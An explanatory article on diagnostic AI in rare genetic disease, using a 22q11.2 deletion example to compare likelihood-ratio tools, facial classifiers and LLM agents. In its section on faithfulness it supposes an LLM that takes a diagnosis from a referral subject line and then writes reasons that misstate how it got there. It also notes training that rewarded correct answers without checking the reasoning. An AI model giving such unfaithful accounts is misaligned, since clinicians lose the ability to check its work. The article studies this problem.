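# Should diagnostic AI in genetics have to show its reasoning from a patient's features to a named disorder?

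## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI to reason from features to a named disorder?

Diagnostic AI in genetics is software that takes what clinicians have observed about a patient, sometimes with DNA data or a photograph of the face, and suggests a named genetic disorder that could explain it. Geneticists call the patient's observable features, such as face shape, growth, symptoms and test findings, the phenotype. A named disorder is a disease with its own entry in a catalogue such as OMIM or Orphanet. Many of these tools also give reasons for their suggestions, and the stated steps from the features to the disorder form a reasoning chain. People who build, use and regulate the tools disagree about whether such a chain should be compulsory.

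### From three findings to a test

Clinicians reasoned this way long before software did. For example, an infant may have tetralogy of Fallot (a combination of four heart defects), a cleft palate and low blood calcium. Each finding has many possible causes and can occur alone in an otherwise healthy child. A geneticist who sees all three will think of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, in which one copy of chromosome 22 is missing a short stretch of DNA.

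GeneReviews' *22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, a chapter of an expert-written online reference last revised in May 2025, gives the frequencies behind that thought. About 64% of people with the deletion have a congenital heart defect, 67% have a palate abnormality, and about half have low calcium because their parathyroid glands are underactive. But only 18% have tetralogy of Fallot, and only 4.4% have a visible cleft palate. A cleft hidden beneath the lining of the mouth, or a soft palate that fails to close during speech, is much more common. So the infant has an uncommon form of a common feature, and a good chain of reasoning has to account for that.

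To compare the infant with thousands of disease descriptions, someone has to put the findings into standard terms, because one doctor may write "low Ca" and another "hypocalcaemic". The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) supplies a single label for each feature, so the infant's record becomes three HPO terms: "Tetralogy of Fallot", "Cleft palate" and "Hypocalcemia". The terms form a hierarchy, which lets a program match tetralogy of Fallot to a disease entry that lists only the broader category of heart malformation. Curators have described more than 8,100 rare diseases in this vocabulary, according to *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023).

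At this point 22q11.2 deletion syndrome is only one possible explanation. A deletion on the short arm of chromosome 10 could also explain all three findings, since it can cause heart defects, a cleft palate and underactive parathyroids. CHARGE syndrome, which usually results from a variant (a difference from the reference DNA sequence) in the gene *CHD7*, can also affect the heart and palate, as can a mother's diabetes during pregnancy. *Variants in KMT2A in Three Individuals with Previous Suspicion of 22q11.2 Deletion* describes three people whose features had suggested the deletion but who carried variants in the gene *KMT2A*. One reason to favour 22q11.2 deletion syndrome is how common it is. *Prenatal Screening and Diagnostic Considerations for 22q11.2 Microdeletions* gives a recent figure of 1 in 2,148 live births, the highest of any syndrome of this type.

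A laboratory then confirms or rules out the diagnosis with a chromosomal microarray, which counts copies of DNA segments across the genome. In about 85% of people with the syndrome, it shows a missing stretch of about 2.5 million DNA letters containing around 40 genes. The older method of examining stained chromosomes under a microscope does not routinely reveal this deletion. In *GraphRareBench*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same process for genetic disease in general, in which a patient's features suggest possible diagnoses and guide the choice of test, and molecular testing confirms many of the diagnoses.

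The deletion is an easy case in one respect, because the microarray result is hard to dispute. Sequencing, however, often finds a variant whose effect nobody knows. The geneticist then uses the patient's features as evidence a second time, to check whether they fit the gene.

### The people in the chain, and what the name is for

A clinical geneticist is a physician who, under the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG)'s *Revised Scope of Practice* (2015), is responsible for the whole evaluation: examining the patient, choosing tests, and interpreting the results in light of the phenotype. A genetic counsellor has specialist training in both genetics and counselling. The US National Society of Genetic Counselors' *Genetic Counselors' Scope of Practice* (2007) lists the counsellor's tasks as taking the family history, estimating the chance that a condition will recur, explaining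 the options, and supporting decisions without pressure. Britain divides the work similarly. The geneticist leads on diagnosis and treatment, and the counsellor on psychosocial matters and the extended family, though their roles overlap considerably, according to *Scope of professional roles within specialist genomic medicine services* (2020), a joint statement by the counsellors' and geneticists' professional bodies (AGNC and CGS).

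The counsellor first considers whether either of the infant's parents carries the deletion. In more than 90% of people with the typical deletion, neither parent carries it. If one parent carries it, each further child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and nobody can predict how severely that child would be affected. GeneReviews therefore recommends testing both parents, even when they seem healthy.

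Surgeons would repair the heart without a named syndrome, but a diagnosis of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome also leads to care that the visible findings would not have prompted: calcium checks every three to six months in infancy and around any operation, irradiated blood for transfusions until tests show a normal immune system, and no live vaccines for infants with abnormal lymphocytes. *Updated clinical practice recommendations for managing children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* (2023) drew on 24 subspecialties.

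Precision medicine goes further by fitting care to the exact biological cause in each patient. Infants whose deletion removes the gene *TBX1* have lower counts of certain immune cells than infants with a deletion elsewhere in the region. Because the deletion leaves only one copy of about 40 genes, a harmful variant in the remaining copy of one of them can cause a second disease, such as the bleeding disorder Bernard-Soulier syndrome. The three initial findings don't show whether a patient's deletion includes *TBX1* or whether a remaining gene copy carries a harmful variant.

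### Why rare disease is hard

The infant's syndrome has an incidence of 1 in 2,148, so most geneticists will have met it, but most catalogued disorders are much rarer. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, counted 6,527 rare disorders as of July 2025, 72.2% of them genetic. They cite estimates that these disorders together affect between 329 and 624 million people, while 85% of them each affect fewer than one person in a million. Orphanet will list a new disorder once the literature describes two unrelated patients, or two members of one family with a clear genetic cause. When an entry is based on only two patients, its "typical features" are whatever those two people had. A geneticist may never see a case, and a program that learns from examples may have almost none to learn from.

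Many patients wait years for a diagnosis. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) analysed responses to a 2022 online survey from 6,507 people in 41 European countries. The average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years. The median was only about nine months, but long waits raised the average, and a quarter of respondents waited more than five years. Nearly all of the delay came after the first medical appointment. Some 22% had consulted at least eight professionals, and 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which included doctors dismissing the symptoms or calling them psychological. Many respondents were recruited through patient organisations and social media, and the analysis excluded people who were still undiagnosed. A Romanian survey, *Diagnostic pathways and unmet healthcare needs in rare diseases*,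 found a similar spread, with nearly half diagnosed within six months of the first consultation and about a third waiting a year or more.

These delays are the main reason to use diagnostic AI of any kind. They do not show whether the software should also explain its diagnoses, partly because "explanation" can mean very different things.

### Three things called an explanation

Some programs reach their answer by a calculation that a reader can inspect. Suppose a program stores how often each feature occurs in children with the 22q11.2 deletion and how often it occurs in the other children a clinic sees. For a heart defect, a palate abnormality and low calcium, it could use the published rates of 64%, 67% and 50% in children with the deletion. Suppose the rates in the other children are 16%, 6.7% and 5% (these are invented). A heart defect is then 4 times as common with the deletion, and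 the other two features are each 10 times as common, so the three together multiply the odds of the deletion by 400. If 1 child in 100 at the clinic has the deletion, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

A program like this explains its answer by showing the calculation that produced it, so a clinician can challenge any number in it. Without the calcium result, the probability drops to 29%, so it would be wise to repeat the blood test. A critic can also challenge the method, because multiplying in this way assumes that the features occur independently of one another within each group of children.

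A neural network that classifies photographs has no such table. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) trained one to sort pictures of faces into five syndromes or "unaffected", with a probability for each. They then applied a separate method that works through the network's layers to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the result. These estimates can be displayed as a picture, called a saliency map, or added up over the eyes, nose and mouth to give a score for each region.

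The network completes its prediction before the map is made. The map shows which parts of the image the network was sensitive to, but not what about those parts mattered. A high score for the nose could reflect a bulbous tip or a prominent bridge, both common in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, or a shadow, so the clinician has to interpret the score medically.

A large language model (LLM), a model trained to produce text, can name a diagnosis and write out reasons in the style of a specialist's letter. For the infant, it might write that the heart defect, cleft palate and low calcium together suggest a 22q11.2 deletion and that a microarray should follow. Of the three kinds of explanation, this one looks most like the human chain of reasoning. But the model generates these reasons as it generates any other text, which does not guarantee that they describe how it reached the diagnosis. Guo and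 colleagues point out that a fluent, medically sensible ranking of diseases likewise does not show whether the model used the evidence in the case or relied on broad associations.

### Faithful, true and useful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the system's answer, even if those reasons are false. An explanation that gives true reasons is still unfaithful if the system didn't use them.

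If a curator mistakenly records cleft palate as a feature of a disorder that never causes it, a program that calculates from the record could rank that disorder first for an infant with a cleft palate and display the cleft palate as the main reason. The explanation would be faithful, because the cleft palate did push the disorder to the top, but it would be false, because the disorder doesn't cause cleft palate.

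Suppose the subject line of the infant's referral letter reads "DiGeorge syndrome?", an older name for much the same condition as 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. An LLM takes its answer from that line, then writes that tetralogy of Fallot, cleft palate and low calcium all occur in that syndrome. This is true, but the model would have given the same answer for a child with normal calcium and a different one without the subject line. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, because it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A clinician who reads it may mistake the referring doctor's guess for a second opinion.

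Both explanations would be plausible, meaning that a reader would find them convincing. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text, and it is the easiest of these properties to mistake for the others. An explanation is verified when somebody has checked its factual claims against the patient, the literature or a laboratory test. They must confirm that the infant has a cleft palate, that cleft palate occurs in the disorder, and that the findings favour this disorder over the alternatives. An explanation can fail on the last point even if every sentence in it is true. For example, one that never mentions the chromosome 10 deletion overstates the case for the disorder.

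An explanation may be faithful and true without improving a decision, because the geneticist had already ordered the microarray, and a false one may help by accident if it prompts someone to examine the palate again. Researchers test faithfulness by altering the supposed reason and seeing whether the AI's answer changes. They test truth by checking the explanation's claims. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, they have to compare clinicians who saw the explanation with clinicians who did not.

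### Trust and appropriate reliance

Explanations should help clinicians follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Appropriate reliance is a better goal than trust, which developers often hope explanations will produce, because trust is an attitude and patients are affected by what clinicians do.

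Trust and appropriate reliance can diverge, as an invented example shows. A tool is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, clinicians accept 65 of the 80 correct suggestions and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. When the developer adds well-written reasons, they accept 78 of the correct suggestions and 18 of the wrong ones. Total acceptance rises from 70 cases to 96, and a questionnaire would probably record a rise in trust. But the share of the tool's errors that clinicians catch falls from three quarters to a tenth. Since clinicians cannot know at the time which suggestions are wrong, an explanation is most useful if it looks weaker when the suggestion is wrong.

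The harm from an error depends on what follows it. If a tool wrongly suggests 22q11.2 deletion syndrome for the infant, it does little harm at first, because the microarray will show no deletion there and may well reveal one on chromosome 10. The harm grows if a persuasive chain of reasoning keeps the clinician pursuing the syndrome after that result, since each month spent doing so delays the correct diagnosis. GeneReviews advises against a further targeted test for the deletion when a microarray designed to cover the region has found none. Rejecting a correct suggestion also does harm. A clinician might dismiss the syndrome because the child's face looks ordinary, although the facial features vary and may be absent, especially in people of African American descent.

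## How do current tools get from features to a disorder?

Only some tools display the calculation that produced their answer, so a rule that every tool must show its reasoning chain would affect designs differently. The designs also differ in accuracy.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, introduced LIRICAL, a program that treats each of a patient's features as the result of a diagnostic test. As in the calculation for the 22q11.2 deletion, each feature multiplies the odds of the disorder. The multiplier is the feature's likelihood ratio (LR), its frequency in people with the disorder divided by its frequency in people without it:

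posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds of the disorder before anyone considers the features, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 4,000 patients has the disorder, so the prior odds are 1 to 3,999. The patient has three features with ratios of 60, 20 and 10, which multiply to 12,000. The posterior odds are then about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The clinician looks for a fourth feature and doesn't find it. If its absence is a fifth as common in people with the disorder as in people without it, the ratio is 0.2, and the probability falls to about 38%. A tool can use an absent feature this way only if somebody records that it is absent. Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on 384 published cases, and the data for at least half of them listed no absent features.

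The numerator of each ratio comes from the disease descriptions that accompany the HPO. Curators found, for example, that 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures, so LIRICAL uses a frequency of about 4%. Where the descriptions give no frequency, it uses 100%. The denominator is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how common each of some 13,000 abnormalities is in the general population. LIRICAL instead uses the feature's average frequency across all the other diseases in the database, on the assumption that the patient has some genetic disease. If only 13 of 7,622 other diseases include a feature, and everyone with the candidate disorder has it, the ratio is at least 586, so one unusual feature can outweigh several common ones.

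LIRICAL multiplies DNA evidence into the same product. It compares the variants expected in someone with the disorder, in one or both copies of the gene, with how often apparently harmful variants in that gene occur in the general population.

One published case shows what a LIRICAL user sees. The patient had ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, with five typical features, namely ataxia (poor coordination), dysmetria (misjudging the distance of a movement), slurred speech, an abnormal foot reflex and a shrunken cerebellum. The researchers added an unrelated feature, severe short-sightedness, to make the test harder. They also inserted the causative variant into an otherwise normal exome, the protein-coding part of the genome. LIRICAL ranked the syndrome first out of 7,623 diseases, with a probability of 99.8%. The starting odds were about 1 to 7,600, so the combined ratio was about 4.4 million.

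On the screen, a bar for each feature shows how strongly it counts for or against the disorder. A user can point at the bar to see that the second-ranked disease scored lower because its description included ataxia but not the more specific dysmetria. A user can also remove short-sightedness from the patient's features and run the program again. The bars represent the factors that the program multiplies, so the display shows the actual calculation.

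The chain can still be wrong. A bar's height doesn't show whether the frequency behind it comes from 437 patients or from the 100% default. A larger problem, as *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) points out, is that LIRICAL's multiplication assumes the features are independent. But a shrunken cerebellum can cause ataxia, dysmetria and slurred speech, so counting all four separately overstates the evidence. In the illustrative example, if the feature with a ratio of 20 always accompanies the one with a ratio of 60, it adds no information, and the correct probability is 13%, not 75%.

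The result also depends on the prior. The original LIRICAL program gave every disease in its database the same prior probability. The database had grown to 8,297 diseases by the time of *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024), so each disease started at 1 in 8,297, and the three illustrative features would give a probability of 59%. Beckwith and colleagues built ClintLR, an extension that lets clinicians raise the prior for a group of diseases they suspect. A setting of 5 makes each disease in the group about six times as likely at the start, and the same three features then give about 90%.

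ClintLR improved the average rank of the correct diagnosis in 787 published cases. However, the researchers always boosted a group chosen to fit the correct diagnosis, so the test shows the benefit of a good hunch. They acknowledge that a bad hunch can lower the correct diagnosis's rank. A clinician who wants to check the reasoning therefore needs to see the prior as well as the bars.

LIRICAL placed the correct gene among its top three in 92.9% of the 384 test cases when it had DNA data, and the correct disease among its top three in 43.7% when it had only the patient's features. Both tests used cases from published reports, and for the DNA test the researchers inserted the known variants into exome data.

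*Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes a patient with a variant of uncertain significance in the gene *ARID1B*. From exome data and seven HPO terms, including low muscle tone and a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, LIRICAL ranked *ARID1B* first with a probability of 96%. This ranking, together with other evidence, helped reclassify the variant as likely pathogenic.

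Later tools have made the arithmetic less direct. *CAVaLRi* adds a ratio for how the variant is inherited in the family, then uses statistical learning to weight each type of evidence. A reader can still inspect every component but can't look up the weights in the medical literature, because they were chosen to make the program as accurate as possible.

### Matching the phenotype to the genes

Exomiser, one of the most widely used programs in this field, starts from the patient's DNA. Sequencing typically finds tens or hundreds of variants that look harmful, almost all of them unrelated to the patient's condition. Exomiser filters out variants that are too common or unlikely to matter, then compares the remaining genes to find the one that best fits the phenotype.

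*An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* describes how Exomiser scores the fit between a patient's features and a gene. For each gene, the program compares the patient's HPO terms with the features of human diseases that the gene causes, and with those of mice and zebrafish in which the gene is altered. It makes the same comparisons for genes whose products interact with the candidate's. The best match becomes a phenotype score between 0 and 1. Exomiser halves this score if the gene causes a known disease but the patient's variants don't fit the disease's pattern of inheritance, for example if the patient has one damaged copy of the gene and the disease requires two. The program then combines the phenotype score with a variant score and ranks the genes.

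These two scores are steps in the calculation, so showing them accurately reveals part of the tool's reasoning. But a phenotype score of 0.8 measures similarity, not an 80% chance of disease. It could come from a close match to a human disorder or to a mouse with a neighbouring gene altered, and a clinician would treat those two matches very differently. Identifying the gene doesn't always identify the disorder either, since *LMNA* alone is linked to 11 diseases.

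Given DNA data, Exomiser ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, according to *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025). Reese and colleagues also tested it without DNA, using only HPO terms from 5,213 published cases. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of them, compared with 23.6% for the best of seven LLMs. That LLM was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current LLMs.

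### Classifying a face

Many genetic disorders affect the face, and a classifier can learn to recognise them from photographs without using any medical vocabulary. The best-known early system is DeepGestalt (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, 2018), which the company FDNA built into its Face2Gene app. DeepGestalt finds the face in a photograph, locates 130 landmarks on it and straightens it. It then crops several regions, including the eyes, nose and mouth, and converts each to a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image. For each region, a separate neural network scores the resemblance to every syndrome in the system. DeepGestalt then averages each syndrome's scores across the regions and ranks the syndromes by their averages.

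The developers first trained the networks to tell people apart using almost 500,000 photographs of 10,575 individuals, because no collection of patient photographs is large enough to train a network from scratch. They then retrained the networks on photographs of patients with known syndromes. In a test on 502 photographs, the first ten suggestions included the correct syndrome 91% of the time.

DeepGestalt scores how closely regions of a patient's face resemble those seen in each syndrome, without ever identifying features such as a short nose or widely spaced eyes. These regional scores, such as a strong resemblance around the eyes to one syndrome, are the closest thing it has to a reason for its ranking. A saliency map, like those Sümer and colleagues made for their classifier, would be produced after the ranking and play no part in it, although it might still describe the network's behaviour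 well.

Song, He and colleagues (2025), in *Association in Facial Phenotype, Gene, Disease*, tried to make the reasons easier to read by replacing photographs with a table. They collected 1,147 records from 509 publications, describing patients' facial features, genes and variants in standard terms, and trained ordinary classifiers on the records that named a disease. The best classifier they compared was right in 78.7% of test cases. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

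In one patient whom a classifier assigned to Coffin-Siris syndrome 1, *ARID1B* received the most credit. That is reasonable because variants in that gene cause the syndrome, but it also means the input nearly contained the answer. Two of the five most influential facial features, an outturned upper lip and an outturned lower lip, did not appear in the HPO's description of the syndrome. Song and colleagues suggest that they may be new clues, but they may also be chance patterns in a small dataset, which had only 689 labelled records for 211 diseases. SHAP calculated each feature's influence after the classifier had finished. Giving a model named features as input makes its reasons easier to read, but the displayed reasons are still not the computation that produced the diagnosis.

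### Naming the facial features first

In another design, one model identifies features in the photograph and names them in medical terms, and a second step works out the disorder from those features alone. A clinician who looks at the patient's face and disagrees that the mouth is wide could then remove that feature and see whether the diagnosis changes.

FaceMesh2HPO covers the first half of this route. For *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination*, Hellmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 clinicians to mark which facial features were present or absent in photographs. The annotation tool initially hid each patient's diagnosis to avoid influencing the clinicians. Quality checks left 1,230 photographs of 1,001 people, covering ten disorders. The software fits a three-dimensional mesh of 478 points to each face. It then uses a separate model for each of 107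 HPO terms, from broad categories down to specific features. After training each model, the software discards the points that contributed little, and the models for more specific terms use only the remaining points.

FaceMesh2HPO produces HPO terms but does not name a disorder. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that a program such as LIRICAL could use the terms to do that. The combined reasoning would be easy to follow, but the detection of features is still weak. The average AUROC across the terms was 0.750. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen face with the feature than to one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. The best models reached about 0.89, but some models for specific features were close to 0.5. LIRICAL would treat a wrongly detected feature as present and multiply by its likelihood ratio.

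A concept bottleneck model combines both steps in a single system. Its first part scores a fixed list of named features, or concepts, and its second part predicts the disorder from those scores alone, so if the second part is simple enough to inspect, the displayed chain appears to be the whole computation.

But a feature's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the first part gives "wide mouth" a score between 0 and 1, and the developers train both parts together to get the disorder right. The first part might learn to score wide mouths at 0.71 in people with Williams syndrome and 0.74 in everyone else. A clinician would read both scores as "wide mouth", but the second part would use the difference to pick out Williams syndrome. The diagnosis would then be based on something about the face that isn't on the list of named features.

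Developers can narrow this channel by training the two parts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each feature. This can reduce accuracy, because facial features come in degrees. Information about the syndrome can also still get through in another way. If most of the training photographs with joined eyebrows show people with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the first part may learn to recognise the syndrome from the whole face and report joined eyebrows whenever it does, so the reported feature would depend on the syndrome it is supposed to help identify.

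Leakage is a reasonable worry for FaceMesh2HPO because its models were trained on only ten disorders. Hellmann and colleagues also tested it on 75 photographs of people with 17 disorders, 11 of which were not in the training data. Performance changed little for some of the new disorders, such as Sotos syndrome, and more for others, such as Mowat-Wilson syndrome. Leakage could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since each new disorder had only two to five photographs. The researchers also say they still need to reconcile the points the models select with the regions experts would choose. A model that reports a feature of the lips may be relying on another part of the face.

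### Reasoning over the whole record

An LLM can work directly from a doctor's notes, without a list of features. Chen, Zhou and colleagues built RaDaR, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). Given a patient's record, it summarises the main findings, lists possible diagnoses, discusses how well each fits and gives its answer. The team also tested it in a randomised trial with physicians.

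RaDaR learned to reason from features to a diagnosis by training on about 154,000 worked examples. Roughly a third came from published case reports. For the rest, the team sampled features from Orphanet's disease descriptions, including a few misleading ones, and used GPT-4o to turn them into patient stories. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, then generated a chain of reasoning and a diagnosis for each case. When its diagnosis was wrong, the team gave it the correct one, had it redo the reasoning, and kept the corrected version for training, so some of the reasoning RaDaR learned from was produced to support a diagnosis that had already been supplied.

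In a second stage of training, RaDaR made several attempts at the same case, and the team rewarded those that ended in the correct diagnosis over those that did not. No one had to check whether the reasoning was sound, so a lucky guess with a bad argument could also be rewarded.

RaDaR's written reasoning may or may not have shaped its diagnosis, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. An LLM generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the diagnosis that follows. But the model can still draw on the whole record, and it might have given the same diagnosis after quite different reasoning.

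The researchers tested RaDaR on patient records from four hospitals, cutting off each record before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the largest source with 211 patients, RaDaR's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 66.92% of cases, compared with 61.80% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. RaDaR's results at the other three hospitals ranged from 48.08% to 84.07%.

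### Agents that search and recheck

An agent system surrounds an LLM with tools and lets it use them over several rounds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, which works as follows:

1. An LLM converts the doctor's notes into HPO terms.
2. Search tools collect web pages, papers and similar patients from a bank of 67,795 cases. Other diagnostic programs suggest disorders from the HPO terms.
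3. If there is exome data, Exomiser ranks the variants, and the central LLM weighs them alongside the evidence so far.
4. The LLM drafts a list of disorders, searches for information on each one and reconsiders the list. If it rejects every candidate, the system collects more evidence and starts again.
5. Once a ranked list has survived this check, the LLM writes an explanation for each disorder with links to its sources. A final step removes links that don't work.

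The LLM writes the explanation last, after it has ranked the disorders. It uses the same stored evidence for both, so the explanation may well agree with the ranking, but nothing in the design guarantees this. Specialists judged 95.4% of the references accurate in a sample of cases, but that doesn't show that the references determined the ranking.

Given only HPO terms, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.18% of cases, averaged across the test collections. The next best method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, reached 33.39%. Most of DeepRare's advantage came from the tools around its LLM. On five public collections, GPT-4o averaged 26.11% alone and 54.67% inside DeepRare. Both LLMs are now old, and a current one would probably score higher on its own.

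Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 64.4% and the physicians in 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but saw only the HPO terms. They could not examine the patient, ask questions or read the original notes, so the test left out much of what makes an experienced physician useful.

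When also given exome data, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 69.1% of 168 cases at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. At a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare did so in 63.6% of 162 cases and Exomiser in 58.0%. Since DeepRare contains Exomiser, the difference comes from the LLM and the searches, which added about 22 correct first choices in Shanghai and 9 in Hunan.

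Newer systems use the LLM for narrower tasks. *RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four LLM modules, each of which assesses one type of evidence: the phenotype, RNA, earlier reports of the variant, or computer predictions of its effect. A final step combines their assessments with the DNA evidence and ranks the variants. A clinician can see the scores that entered the ranking, but the judgement behind each score still comes from an LLM.

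RareCollab ranked the correct gene first in 62% of 119 patients from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The same underlying model did so in 14% when the researchers gave it all the evidence without dividing it up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the phenotype and a list of candidate genes, reached 33%. RareCollab also found the correct gene more often than Exomiser, with gains of 20% to 27% depending on how many top-ranked genes the researchers counted. In one patient, a variant deep in a non-coding stretch of the gene *NBAS* disrupted how the cell reads the gene. RNA evidence of this disruption helped RareCollab rank the patient's two harmful variants first and second, while Exomiser ranked the gene 19th.

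In Chen's CausalOdyssey, from October 2026, a conventional program selects 30 candidate disorders, and four LLM agents then work through them. Only one of the agents can change the order. The others give a verdict on the top candidate, suggest what to check next and write a summary for the clinician, so removing the summary would not change the ranking.

The agent that does reorder the list scores each candidate, and this score has a 40% weight when averaged with the conventional program's score. A candidate gains a fixed bonus if the agent cites a biological pathway that a database links to the disorder or its genes, so the citation is part of the computation. The LLM's contribution to accuracy was less clear. On 1,122 cases, a version that rescored the candidates without any LLM did about as well overall, with 36.3% correct first choices against 35.3% with the LLM. The LLM improved accuracy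 considerably for metabolic diseases but reduced it on cases from published reports.

LLM-based systems can also give different answers to the same case. When Chen removed agents that had no power over the ranking and ran CausalOdyssey again, first-place accuracy still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Two runs of RareCollab disagreed about 9% of the time on whether the correct gene came first. LIRICAL's multiplication always gives the same result from the same inputs, so a second clinician can reproduce the chain.

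### The cost of a fixed vocabulary

LIRICAL and Exomiser need HPO terms, and a doctor's notes contain much that no term captures. Two teams measured this loss by giving their own LLMs first the full record and then only the phenotype. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested RaDaR, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model, RareSeek-R1, in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*.

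| Model and source of records | Patients | Correct diagnosis ranked | Full record | Phenotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaDaR, Peking Union | 211 | in first five | 66.92% | 35.07% |
| RaDaR, Xuanwu | 35 | in first five | 72.57% | 28.57% |
| RaDaR, Xijing | 27 | in first five | 84.07% | 55.56% |
| RareSeek-R1, hospitals that supplied its training data | 4,306 | first | 68.4% | 19.2% |

The restriction prevented RaDaR from making a correct suggestion for about 67 of the 211 patients at Peking Union. Conventional programs did even worse on automatically extracted terms. Without DNA data, Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 5.7% of the cases in the table's last row.

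Part of the loss is information that doesn't fit in a list of features, such as the order in which symptoms appeared, the response to a drug or an illness in a sibling. Some of this is legitimate evidence that any good clinician would use, but some may nearly reveal the diagnosis, since Yang and colleagues include the patient's own genetic findings among the useful contents of the full record.

Another part of the loss comes from poor extraction. Software that turns notes into HPO terms misses some features and picks up others that are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the extracted terms that matched the HPO's description of the patient's confirmed disease. In patients with more than four such terms, Exomiser then ranked the diagnosis in its top five 42.7% of the time, up from 13.4%. In patients with one or none, its performance did not improve. No one could filter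 the terms this way in practice, because it requires knowing the diagnosis. But the result shows that irrelevant terms caused much of the loss in patients who also had many relevant ones.

The older methods compete well when people choose the terms carefully. RareBench is a public collection of about 1,200 cases, each given as a list of HPO terms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that LIRICAL ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than any other method they tested on it, including every LLM. LIRICAL may have had an advantage, since 370 of the cases come from the collection its developers assembled to test it. The LLMs did better when the researchers counted the first five suggestions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss then included the correct diagnosis in 55.02% of cases and RaDaR in 53.93%, ahead of all the conventional tools. Yang and colleagues also compared methods on RareBench, but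 did not include LIRICAL. RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 35.3% and Exomiser in 23.2%. When they counted the first ten suggestions, RareSeek-R1 and Exomiser were level at about 57.5%.

The type of input can matter more than the design of the tool. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran DeepRare on the Peking Union records, it scored about 32%, which was about 35 points below RaDaR with the full record. Their version of DeepRare was incomplete, because one of its component programs was unavailable and they had only part of its case bank. Even so, its score was close to the 35% that RaDaR scored from the phenotype alone. At the two smaller hospitals in the table, it scored higher than RaDaR did without the full record.

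Chen, Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. An LLM could propose HPO terms from the notes, a clinician could correct them, and LIRICAL could use the corrected list in a calculation that anyone can check. The calculation would still leave out anything HPO has no term for, so a clinician would have to weigh the sibling's illness or the response to a drug separately.

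## Why require the chain, and what do laws and professional standards ask for?

Suppose a paediatrician photographs a short four-year-old with a heart murmur and uploads the picture to an app, which returns only "Noonan syndrome, 89%". Noonan syndrome is a fairly common genetic disorder that affects growth, the heart and the face. Typical facial features include widely spaced eyes, drooping eyelids and low-set ears. People who think the app should have to give reasons want them for different purposes, and a list of facial features would serve some better than others.

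### What the reasons are for

The usual argument for requiring the chain is that a clinician can compare the stated features with the patient. If the software lists low-set ears and the child's ears are in the normal position, the paediatrician has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Many developers share this view. Robinson and colleagues put "interpretable" in the title of their paper on LIRICAL, and Zhao and colleagues put "traceable reasoning" in the title of theirs on DeepRare. The US Congress relied on the same idea when it exempted some diagnostic software from regulation.

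Comparing the app's listed features with the child catches errors only if wrong diagnoses tend to come with features the child visibly lacks. Suppose the 89% is accurate, so 11 of every 100 children with this result have some other condition. Suppose also that the app lists a feature the child lacks in 5 of those 11 cases (this number and those below are invented). An attentive clinician can catch those errors. The other 6 children do have widely spaced eyes and low-set ears, because related disorders such as cardiofaciocutaneous syndrome cause them too, so the comparison makes the wrong diagnosis look more credible. The app may also list an absent feature for 10 of the 89 children it diagnosed correctly. A clinician who rejected every mismatch would then lose 10 correct diagnoses to catch 5 wrong ones.

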